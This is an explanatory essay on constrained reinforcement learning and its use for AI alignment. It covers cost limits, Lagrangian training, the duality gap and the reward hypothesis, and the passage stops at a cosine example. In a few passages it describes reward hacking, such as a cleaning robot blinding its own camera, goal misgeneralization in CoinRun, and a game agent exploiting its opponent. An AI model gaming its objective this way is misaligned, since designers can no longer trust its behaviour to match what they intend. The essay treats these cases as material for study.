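# Constrained reinforcement learning and the alignment of advanced AI

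## What is a cost-constrained agent, and what is it meant to fix?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a software agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more separately measured costs below limits a designer sets. Engineers developed the theory with communication networks and queues in mind. Since about 2017, researchers have used it to train neural networks, first for simulated robots and later for language models. Some expect it to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its users intend. Others doubt it, mainly because someone still has to define the costs.

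### Reward, cost and threshold

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for example, a robot's position and the obstacles around it) and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. It can be random, giving each available action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that even an endless episode has a finite return.

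The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual training procedure as alternating between two phases. First the agent collects experience by acting under its current policy, and then the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

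Whatever the designer wants from such an agent has to fit into the one reward number. The constrained version gives the designer more places to put things. Its standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define as an ordinary decision process plus a set of cost functions and a limit for each one. A cost function has the same form as a reward function: it takes a single step (the state, the action, the state that followed) and returns a number. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, Cᵢ(π) for the expected total of the i-th cost, and dᵢ for the threshold on that cost. The problem is then:

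maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

The policies that meet every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest reward. A policy that exceeds a limit even slightly is excluded, however high its reward. Once a policy's cost is below the limit, reducing it further brings no additional reward.

The limit in this definition applies to an average, so an agent can meet it and still do a lot of damage in a single episode. A robot that breaks nothing in ninety-nine episodes and twenty-five vases in the hundredth has an average cost of 0.25 vases per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations, including stricter ones that cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state or set a limit that must hold at every step with probability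 one. The average version is among the most popular, which they attribute to its convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so much the same methods work for both.

The designer supplies the reward, the cost and the threshold, and the algorithm learns the policy. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a test suite built around this separation. In a cluttered space, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. By default the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a vase or entering a marked danger area, and 0 otherwise. The suite doesn't set a threshold, because Ray, Achiam and Amodei think the human designer should choose it.

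OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* suite (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training and hopes it is large enough. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

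### A delivery robot with two routes

For example, suppose a robot delivers parcels and chooses between two routes on each run. The fast route crosses a busy courtyard and has reward 10 and cost 1. The slow route goes around it and has reward 4 and cost 0. The designer sets a threshold of 0.25 on the average cost per run.

Suppose the robot takes the fast route with probability p. Its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is p. Reward increases with p, so the best permitted policy has the highest p the threshold allows, which is 0.25, for an expected reward of 5.5. The robot would incur no cost if it always took the slow route, but its reward would be 4. Always taking the fast route would raise the reward to 10, at four times the permitted cost.

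The best policy here involves a coin toss, even though the robot knows which route earns more reward and would have no reason to randomise without the constraint. Randomising lets it use up an allowance that covers the fast route only some of the time. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) proves a general version of this for systems with finitely many states and one limit on average cost, under a technical condition on which states the system can reach. If any policy can meet the limit, some optimal policy is either a fixed rule or a mixture of two fixed rules, with a biased coin deciding between them at each step.

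The example also shows that an optimal policy will typically use its full cost allowance whenever doing so increases reward. A designer who thinks that crossing the courtyard one time in four is too often has to change the threshold or the cost function, because no other part of the problem represents that judgment.

### How training finds the policy

For a small environment whose workings the designer knows completely, linear programming (a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints) finds the best policy directly, as Achiam and colleagues note. That stops being practical when the policy is a neural network steering a robot from raw sensor readings. A common tool there is the Lagrangian method, which folds reward and cost into a single score:

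R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The symbol λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it works as a price on cost. It can be zero but never negative. The algorithm changes the policy to push the score up and changes the multiplier to push the score down, so the price climbs for as long as the policy is over its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the whole arrangement as a feedback controller. A thermostat is a fair comparison: the measured cost is the temperature reading, the threshold is the dial setting, and the multiplier is how hard the system works to close the gap. One round of training goes like this:

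1. The agent acts under its current policy for a batch of episodes, while the algorithm records rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm averages the cost and compares it with the threshold.
3. It raises the multiplier if the cost was over the threshold and lowers it if there was slack. In symbols, λ becomes λ + α(C(π) − d), or zero if that comes out negative, where α is a step size.
4. It updates the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost, and the next round begins.

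(A fixed penalty would keep only the first and last of these steps, with λ chosen in advance.)

Suppose the delivery robot starts the loop with λ at zero. Cost carries no penalty at first, so the robot learns to take the fast route every time. Its average cost is 1, which is 0.75 over the threshold, so λ starts to climb. The fast route is worth 10 − λ to the robot and the slow route is worth 4, so the slow route is worth more once λ passes 6. If the robot then switches over completely, its cost falls to 0, which is 0.25 under the threshold, and λ drifts back down until the fast route is worth more again.

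Each all-fast round raises λ by 0.75α and each all-slow round lowers it by 0.25α, so in the long run the robot spends one round in four on the fast route. The average over rounds meets the limit exactly, but the policy in each round is either over the limit or more cautious than necessary.

That description is exaggerated, because a real algorithm changes the policy gradually and can settle on a mixture. But Stooke and colleagues did see the cost and the multiplier repeatedly rise and fall throughout some of their training runs, and they point out that overshoot and oscillation are inherent in the method. The proofs that it eventually converges on a policy within the limits assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many over-limit policies before the multiplier takes full effect. To address this, Stooke and colleagues make the multiplier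 also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing, whereas the standard rule only accumulates past violations. Overshoot is a nuisance in a simulator, but a physical robot learning among people actually carries out each over-limit policy.

### From networks to neural networks

The method long predates the interest in AI safety. Beutler and Ross were thinking of communication and computer systems, whose operators might want the best average performance subject to a limit on how often the system crashes. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes gave the theory a unified treatment, and later papers cite it for the model. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the typical problem as one controller minimising one cost while keeping others within bounds, with delays, losses and throughput as the quantities of interest.

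In an example from Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), a transmitter would minimise delay by always sending at full power, because a stronger signal is more likely to get through. The engineer therefore minimises delay subject to limits on average and peak power. The meaning of the cost is clear here because power is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure. Agreeing on what the cost means is harder when it is supposed to represent something like harm.

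Achiam and colleagues brought this approach to deep learning in 2017 with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which they presented as the first general-purpose algorithm of its type to offer guarantees throughout training. At each update, CPO searches among policies close to the current one for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit, rather than waiting for a multiplier to build up over many rounds. They proved a bound on how far the next policy can exceed the limit, which shrinks as the permitted step gets smaller, and called the result "near-constraint satisfaction". The bound applies to an idealised update that the practical algorithm only approximates, and Achiam later blamed errors in that approximation for CPO's failures on harder tasks.

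Two years after CPO, Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for "safe exploration", the problem of learning by trial and error without doing damage in the process.

### The problems at stake

Safe exploration is only one concern of alignment researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes several others, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. It notes that a designer who writes down "perform task X" should often have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Constrained reinforcement learning takes that suggestion almost literally. The question is which of the following problems a cost with a limit addresses.

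The broadest problem is the misspecified objective. The designer writes a reward function that looks right, but an agent that maximises it behaves badly, even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In OpenAI's car example, if the pay per trip is high and the collision fine is low, reckless driving maximises the reward.

Harmful side effects come from what the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and the designer may not be able to list every possible disruption in advance.

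Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure through behaviour that defeats the measure's purpose. If the cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its own vision. Amodei and colleagues class side effects and reward hacking as ways of ending up with the wrong objective, so these first three problems overlap, and a remedy for one may also help with the others.

Unsafe exploration is different because it can happen even when the objective is good. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it might try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. OpenAI's example is a factory robot arm that starts training by flailing at random while people work nearby. In both cases the harm happens during training, regardless of the final policy.

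The last problem is that a trained system's aims can differ from the objective that trained it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct, but in the training levels going right always led to the coin, so an agent that had learned to go right earned the same reward as one that had learned to get the coin. More varied training greatly reduced the failure in this game, even when the coin was placed randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels.

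*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later extended the definition of this failure beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. This condition distinguishes an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is unable to pursue the intended one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already used the term "inner alignment" for the more specific worry that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser with its own objective. The paper described its argument as still speculative.

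The failure seen in CoinRun can also occur with costs, because a cost is a training signal just as a reward is. If every vase in training stood on a red mat, a robot that never broke one might have learned to stay off red mats rather than to avoid breaking vases.

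## Why do some researchers expect constraints to help with alignment?

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues remarked that giving an agent a reward and some constraints can be more convenient than designing all of its behaviour through the reward. Ray and colleagues developed this into the argument behind their 2019 proposal on safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task and that constraints are a natural way to do so, but they did not champion a particular algorithm.

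### Keeping safety apart from the task

Suppose a self-driving taxi can fit in three extra $20 trips a day by driving recklessly, but causes one extra collision every ten days. It earns an extra $60 a day for an extra 0.1 collisions a day, so a fine for collisions has to exceed $600 each before careful driving earns more. If the operator doubles the fare, the fine has to exceed $1,200, even though nobody's view of collisions has changed. A limit on the collision rate would not need to change. OpenAI says that with constraints "we pick outcomes" and let algorithms work out the trade-offs.

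For the same reason, Ray and colleagues object to definitions of safety based only on the reward, such as requiring the return to stay above a minimum or not to vary much. A taxi that hit a pedestrian every week could count as safe under these definitions if it earned a steady income. The researchers also reject defining an agent as safe if it can always get back to where it was. They grant that this is a good rule of thumb for some robots, but it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as a cooking robot cracking an egg.

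These researchers also argue from engineering practice. Safety engineers reduce harm by identifying hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keeping the system away from them. Ray and colleagues cite NASA's general safety requirements as an example. Similarly, a boiler designer sets a maximum pressure without calculating how much extra steam would justify exceeding it. Constrained reinforcement learning likewise sets a threshold on a cost. The analogy is weaker when it comes to deciding what to limit, because boiler designers know from physics and past accidents which pressures are dangerous, while designers of AI systems may have no comparable knowledge about the harms that matter most.

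Their most technical argument is that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight. The $600 fine was easy to calculate only because the example gave the number of extra trips and collisions. In a real project, those numbers depend on which ways of driving the agent discovers, so the designer has to train an agent to find out what a given fine does. A fine that is too low leaves reckless driving profitable, while one that is too high may keep the agent from learning anything useful, so that the taxi never leaves the garage. Even a fine that leads to a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning.

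Ray and colleagues say that constraints resolve both the difficulty of choosing a weight and the difficulty of keeping the agent safe during training. The first claim follows almost directly from the method. The second is true only if the algorithm keeps the agent within its limits as it learns, which the Lagrangian method does not guarantee because it can overshoot them.

### When less cost brings no further benefit

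Multi-objective reinforcement learning also separates safety from the task, but without thresholds. Designers score the two separately and look for policies that do well on both. Ray and colleagues say their arguments for separation apply equally well to this approach. They prefer constraints because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions in cost no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A constraint's threshold marks that point, and multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent.

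For example, if a delivery robot is already too quiet for anyone to hear, making it quieter has no value. A fixed penalty on noise would still push the robot to give up deliveries to become quieter, while a robot with a limit on noise would stop making that trade once it was quiet enough.

This argument fits some constraints better than others. It is hard to name a number of injuries below which further reductions stop mattering, so a threshold would instead reflect how many injuries the designer is prepared to accept.

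### Requirements as rates of behaviour

Ray and colleagues combined all the hazards in their experiments into a single limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a designer has several requirements at once, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The work came from a research lab at the video game company Ubisoft and aimed to train computer-controlled characters. The researchers cared more about getting the finished character to behave as its designer wanted than about accidents during training.

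Roy and colleagues describe the designer's work as a loop. The designer decides how the character should behave, writes a reward function for that behaviour, trains an agent and checks the result, usually several times. Most research tries to improve the training step and takes the reward function as given. Roy and colleagues wanted to know how hard it becomes to write the reward function as requirements accumulate.

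Their test agent had to cross an arena to a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own fixed penalty. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
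|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The requirements differ in difficulty as well as number from row to row. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, and all seven weights satisfied that requirement. Lava is a much bigger obstacle, so some of the drop in the second row comes from adding a harder requirement. A finer grid might also have found good agents that this one missed, and Roy and colleagues accept that expertise or a smarter search would reduce the work. But the number of combinations to try grows quickly as requirements are added, whatever they are. With seven weights each, five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

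With constraints, the designer no longer has to search for weights but still has to choose thresholds, which can be just as obscure. If a cost adds up arbitrary penalty points, it is hard to say whether a limit of 40 is strict or lenient. Roy and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues, in experiments published in 2020, first had to train an unconstrained agent to find the range of its costs.

Their remedy is to allow only yes/no costs, like the default 1-or-0 costs in Safety Gym, for whatever behaviour the designer wants to limit. Let γ be the discount factor and Z the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on to the end of the episode. The expected discounted cost is then

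C(π) = Z × P(the behaviour occurs at a step),

where the probability gives earlier steps more weight because of the discounting. Dividing the threshold by Z turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which is simply the permitted rate of the behaviour. In practice they skip the discounting when they check the limit and take the plain average of the cost over a batch of steps. Roy and Romoff (2022), in an article also titled *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a character that jumps too much. It is hard to guess how large a penalty a jump should carry, but a designer can easily decide that the character should jump no more than 10% of the time.

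Yes/no costs also make it easier to encourage a behaviour. If an agent gets a bonus for each step it spends looking at the marker, it may put off reaching the goal to collect more bonuses, and if it is penalised for each step it spends looking away, it may try to end the episode early. With a yes/no cost, the designer limits looking away to 10% of the time, and the agent gains nothing by lengthening or shortening the episode to change its total bonus or penalty.

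Roy and colleagues then imposed five requirements at once: the original three, a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the agent learned to satisfy the requirements but never learned to reach the goal, because almost any attempt to move towards it broke one of them. They fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent was still short of that target, the multiplier on this constraint also increased the weight on the main reward. The agent then met all five requirements and reached the goal.

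Each constrained run lasted 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each run in the grid search. But the 343 grid-search runs with three penalties used about a billion steps in total without producing a good agent, so using constraints saved many steps overall. Roy and colleagues still had to rescale the multipliers, because the multiplier on an unmet requirement can grow until it wrecks training. They showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and its performance collapsed.

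### Tuning and accountability

The problem of choosing weights also arises outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements anywhere in deep learning. They also give a small mathematical example in which no fixed weight gives the right answer, but their argument about tuning applies even when a suitable weight exists.

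They illustrate it with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They require sparsity, meaning that no more than half of the network's weights may be active, which would reduce the compute needed to run it. They first tried a very small penalty coefficient, which left 84.5% of the weights active, and a large one, which left 25.3%. Five more runs, each using a coefficient between the nearest values on either side of the target, left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their one-point tolerance. The search took seven full training runs for one requirement, and the last network was still slightly over the limit.

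These runs took about eight minutes each, so the search took about an hour. For a model that takes weeks to train, seven attempts could be impractical. Adjusting a multiplier during training added less than 2% to a run's time. This experiment offers little support for Ramirez and colleagues' other claim, that overshooting the target hurts performance. The network with 25.3% of its weights active was 99.97% accurate on its training data, and the final one was 99.99% accurate.

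A second experiment supports both claims better. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for the Lagrange multiplier. None of the coefficients gave an average of 70%. The closest on either side gave 54% and 75%, and the classifier with the 75% average was only 74% accurate. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes gave an average of 70%, at 84% accuracy.

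The comparison somewhat favors constraints, because a finer search might have found a good coefficient, as the paper acknowledges. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, two consecutive coefficients in the search. But this also illustrates Ray and colleagues' point about weights, since nobody knew beforehand that 1.83 was the relevant number, whereas 70% was part of the problem from the start.

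Another argument for constraints is that they help the people who oversee a system hold its developers accountable. Ramirez and colleagues say that a fixed penalty lets a developer trade a requirement against performance and quietly relax it. Suppose a company promises that its delivery robots will enter a restricted area in no more than 1% of runs. If it later raises the limit to 3%, anyone who can read the specification can see the change and object. If it had instead used a penalty and lowered the weight from 5 to 4, the change would look like routine tuning, and an outsider couldn't tell how many more runs would go through the restricted area.

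OpenAI predicted in 2019 that developers would eventually measure the safety of their systems just as they measure performance, and that governments might use such measures to set standards. Much of the benefit of such standards comes from publishing a limit and testing systems against it, which a company that trains with fixed penalties can also do. In constrained training, the published limit is also the number the algorithm works towards.

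### What the advocates concede

Ramirez and colleagues list several objections to their position. The most important for alignment is that a penalty sometimes describes what the designer wants better than a constraint does, as with soft preferences and proxies with no clear threshold. They advise deciding first whether something is a preference or a requirement, and using constraints only for requirements. Much of what people want from an AI system, such as tact or good judgment, has no obvious line between acceptable and unacceptable amounts, so by this advice a constraint would often be the wrong tool.

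Ramirez and colleagues also accept that fixed penalties are easier to use. A developer can keep the usual training software, and moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the methods that stabilise it add more settings to tune. But they argue that an adequate trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement. They add that the penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular, and that the difficulty moves to choosing the penalty weight.

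Finally, they concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, but they answer that penalties do no better. This is a fair defence of constraints against penalties, but it gives no assurance that the requirement will hold after deployment.

### Known requirements and unknown wishes

Nearly all of these arguments assume that the designer already knows what to require. Someone who wants a character to jump less can specify a rate instead of guessing a penalty, and someone who needs a half-empty network can get one without seven attempts. Roy and Romoff acknowledge that designers still have to define the costs and thresholds, and that a yes/no cost works only if the designer can detect the behaviour.

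They also describe a case in which the designer had not anticipated the behaviour. An agent trained to play the fighting game *For Honor* learned to exploit a weakness in its scripted opponent by running away and then ambushing it. A designer could add a limit on running away after seeing this, but would have had no reason to write one beforehand, whether as a constraint or as a penalty.

Even a known requirement can be hard to turn into a cost function. Ray and colleagues mention robots that should not injure people, question-answering systems that should not give false answers about medical emergencies, and recommender systems that should not show psychologically harmful content. A sensor can detect many collisions, but detecting a false medical answer takes someone who knows the true one, and people may disagree about which content is psychologically harmful. A threshold makes these requirements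 more precise only after someone has decided what counts as a violation.

Accountability could help a little in learning what people want, because people who can read a constraint's limit can say that it is too loose. But they would be correcting the number and might not notice that the cost function measures the wrong thing.

In reply to the charge that constraints merely move the alignment problem around, Ray and colleagues offer two conjectures about systems that learn their objectives from human data. These are the claims that bear most directly on discovering people's wishes. One is that safety requirements could be easier to learn if an agent's instructions are divided into "do"s and "don't"s, with a reward function for the "do"s and cost functions for the "don't"s. Learning algorithms generally need less data when their designers build in correct assumptions about a problem's structure,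 and Ray and colleagues think this division is such an assumption.

The other conjecture is that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward function learned for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a cost function that penalizes striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. If the conjecture is right, people would not have to teach every new system the same prohibitions.

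Ray and colleagues did not test either conjecture, though they recommended experiments on transferring agents between tasks with the same safety requirements. Their example is also favourable, because hitting people is wrong in almost any job a robot might do. A rule against cutting people would transfer well between factory robots, but it would prevent a surgical robot from performing surgery.

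## Is a constraint anything more than a penalty in the reward?

If a constraint is only a penalty written differently, whatever makes rewards hard to specify also makes constraints hard to specify. The Lagrangian method seems to support this view, because in each round of training the agent maximises reward minus a weighted cost. But the weight changes between rounds, and the delivery robot example shows why it may need to change.

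### The penalty that almost works

The robot's fast route, across the courtyard, has reward 10 and cost 1, and its slow route has reward 4 and cost 0. The limit lets the robot cross on at most a quarter of its runs, so the best permitted policy is to cross on exactly a quarter. Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty for each crossing. If the penalty is below 6, the robot always takes the fast route, and if it is above 6, the robot always takes the slow one. At exactly 6, both routes are worth 4, so crossing on a quarter of runs is among the best policies, but so is crossing on every run. No fixed penalty therefore makes the best permitted policy the only best one.

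This depends on which other routes the robot can take. Suppose there is a third route along the edge of the courtyard, with reward 8 and cost 0.25. Taking it every time is now the best permitted policy, and any fixed penalty between about 2.7 and 16 makes it the robot's best choice. A penalty therefore produces the same behavior as the limit, and it doesn't have to be set precisely. Many real tasks offer intermediate options like this, such as driving a little more slowly, so the two-route robot is an unusually awkward case.

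### Why a correct weight exists

The theory becomes simpler if a policy is described by how often it leads to each state and action. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains the approach, drawing largely on Altman's book. Let x(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less if there is discounting. Up to a constant factor, the expected reward is then

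the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions,

and the expected cost is the same sum with the cost in place of r. The shares also have to fit the environment, since an agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or moves there. All of these conditions are linear in x, so the constrained problem is a linear programme. The solution gives the policy directly: in state s, choose action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share for s.

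If a linear programme of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region. For the robot without a limit, the corners are "always fast" and "always slow". In general, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise. A cost limit cuts through the region and creates a new corner, here at one crossing in four. A fixed penalty changes the scores of the points in the original region but not the region itself, so the new corner is never the single best point.

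A correct weight does exist in another sense. The training method's Lagrangian score, reward − λ(cost − 0.25), credits the robot for any unused allowance. A permitted policy therefore never scores below its reward, and the highest available score at any λ is at least 5.5, the reward of the best permitted policy.

| Weight λ | Best behaviour | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 10 |
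| 5 | always fast | 6.25 |
| 6 | any mixture | 5.5 |
| 7 | always slow | 5.75 |
| 10 | always slow | 6.5 |

The lowest of these scores is 5.5, at a weight of 6. Mathematicians call the search for this lowest score the dual problem. The difference between its answer and the true optimum is the duality gap, which is zero for the robot.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The result isn't obvious, because the expected return is a non-convex function of the action probabilities (changing what the agent does in one state also changes which states it reaches later). But the shares of time can be averaged. For example, suppose the best policy under a limit of 0.1 has reward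 4.6, and the best under a limit of 0.4 has reward 6.4. Some single policy has shares of time halfway between theirs, so its cost is 0.25 and its reward is 5.5. The best reward under a limit of 0.25 is therefore at least 5.5. The same argument works for other limits and mixes, so a graph of the best reward against the limit never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

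Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and constraint limits describe the same set of trade-offs, although the relationship between a particular weight and a particular limit is not simple. This is the best mathematical argument that a constraint is just a penalty.

### What the right weight leaves undecided

Zero duality gap means that the two problems have the same optimal *value*, but an agent trained with the correct weight may still learn a policy that violates the constraint. At a weight of 6, for example, the delivery robot could cross every time and still maximise its score. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weight is enough.

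He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to randomise. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the uniform strategy leaves him nothing to exploit. Likewise, crossing on one run in four is the robot's only policy under which the algorithm leaves the multiplier at 6.

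*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a sharper example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

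Giving the base a reward of 1 and each region a fixed reward does not reliably produce the same behaviour. If one region is worth more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable one. If the regions are worth the same amount but less than 1, the agent returns to base as soon as it can and spends only half its time in the regions. If they are both worth the same amount and more than 1, it can settle in one region and never leave. The right behaviour is optimal only if each region is worth exactly 1, but then every policy is equally good, so the reward gives the agent no guidance.

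With n constraints and finitely many states, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári takes from Altman. An agent with a million states and one constraint may therefore need to randomise in only one of them, in line with Beutler and Ross's earlier result. Without randomisation, though, the delivery robot's reward falls from 5.5 to 4, and Szepesvári shows that in the worst case the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies.

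Designers may still want to avoid randomisation. As he points out, a system that chooses at random how to treat a customer, or how to drive a car, raises questions of accountability and explainability. But requiring a policy that never randomises makes the problem much harder computationally. Even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large problems.

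In ordinary reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, one fixed rule is best wherever the agent starts. Under a limit on average cost, however, what the agent should do in one state can depend on how often it starts in another. Suppose half of the delivery robot's jobs go nowhere near the courtyard. If the limit of 0.25 applies to the average over all jobs, the robot can cross the courtyard on half of the remaining ones. This may be fine when the limit is on battery wear, but the robot's jobs elsewhere don't make people in the courtyard any safer.

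### Giving the agent a running account

During training, the delivery robot swung between all-fast and all-slow rounds. Szepesvári thinks such swings depend partly on whether the policy or the multiplier changes faster. Nearly all the two-speed algorithms he had seen change the multiplier more slowly than the policy. In his small noiseless simulation, only the slower variable settled, so a slow multiplier left the policy swinging between its extremes. He recommends a fast multiplier and a slow policy, though he says he had not seen a complete proof that this works.

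Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the swinging. In their method, the agent observes the current multiplier as well as the state of the environment. During training, it learns what to do at every combination of the two, using ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. After training, the multiplier keeps moving by the usual rule, so a delivery robot using this method would go on switching between routes and keep to its limit over a long period.

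They prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible. That distance shrinks with the multiplier's step size. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin. The guarantee covers the behaviour of the whole system while the multiplier is still being updated. It no longer applies if the designer stops the updates and deploys the agent's current policy. The system must therefore keep measuring its costs after deployment, which is easy for courtyard crossings but could be difficult for harms that only a human reviewer can recognise.

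Memory can also turn a limit into an ordinary penalty. Jiang, Mai and colleagues add accumulated cost to the agent's state and penalize only runs that break the limit. For instance, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could count its crossings and face a huge penalty for each one after the 25th. It would cross 25 times every day without choosing at random, and an ordinary reward would be enough to train it. This is stricter than requiring an average of 25, since the robot can't make up for extra crossings one day with fewer on another.

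The claim that a constraint cannot be written as a reward applies only to certain kinds of reward. Szepesvári states it for a reward over the same states and actions as the original problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar claim about rewards that stay the same over time, for a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones. A reward that changes during training, or that depends on a running total, can express more.

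### Is a limit a rational goal?

These results bear on Richard Sutton's long-standing reward hypothesis, that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

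"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can represent the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over time. Constrained goals can break independence, one of the four classic axioms, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.

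Bowling and colleagues show this with four short histories, but the delivery robot example also shows it. Policy A crosses on a quarter of runs and policy B crosses on every run. The constraint permits only A, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose that on three runs in four, chosen at random, a road closure forces the robot onto the slow route whatever its policy. Under A, the robot now crosses on one run in sixteen, with an average reward of 4.375. Under B, it crosses on a quarter of runs, which the constraint permits, with an average reward of 5.5. The designer now prefers B, although the closure affects both policies equally.

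One could take this as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis or as a sign that limits on averages are a strange thing to want. Which reading is right seems to depend on what the limit is for. If it represents the harm done by each crossing, the reversal is hard to defend, because a crossing is just as dangerous when a closure prevents another one. If the limit is a licence, such as an agreement with the building's owner on how often robots may use the courtyard, then using up spare permissions is sensible. Many of the requirements in the case for constraints resemble licences, but the ones that matter most for alignment are usually about harm.

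### The cosine example and neural networks

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties can fail even more badly in deep learning. Their illustration, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε,

where ε lies between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as x increases and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87.

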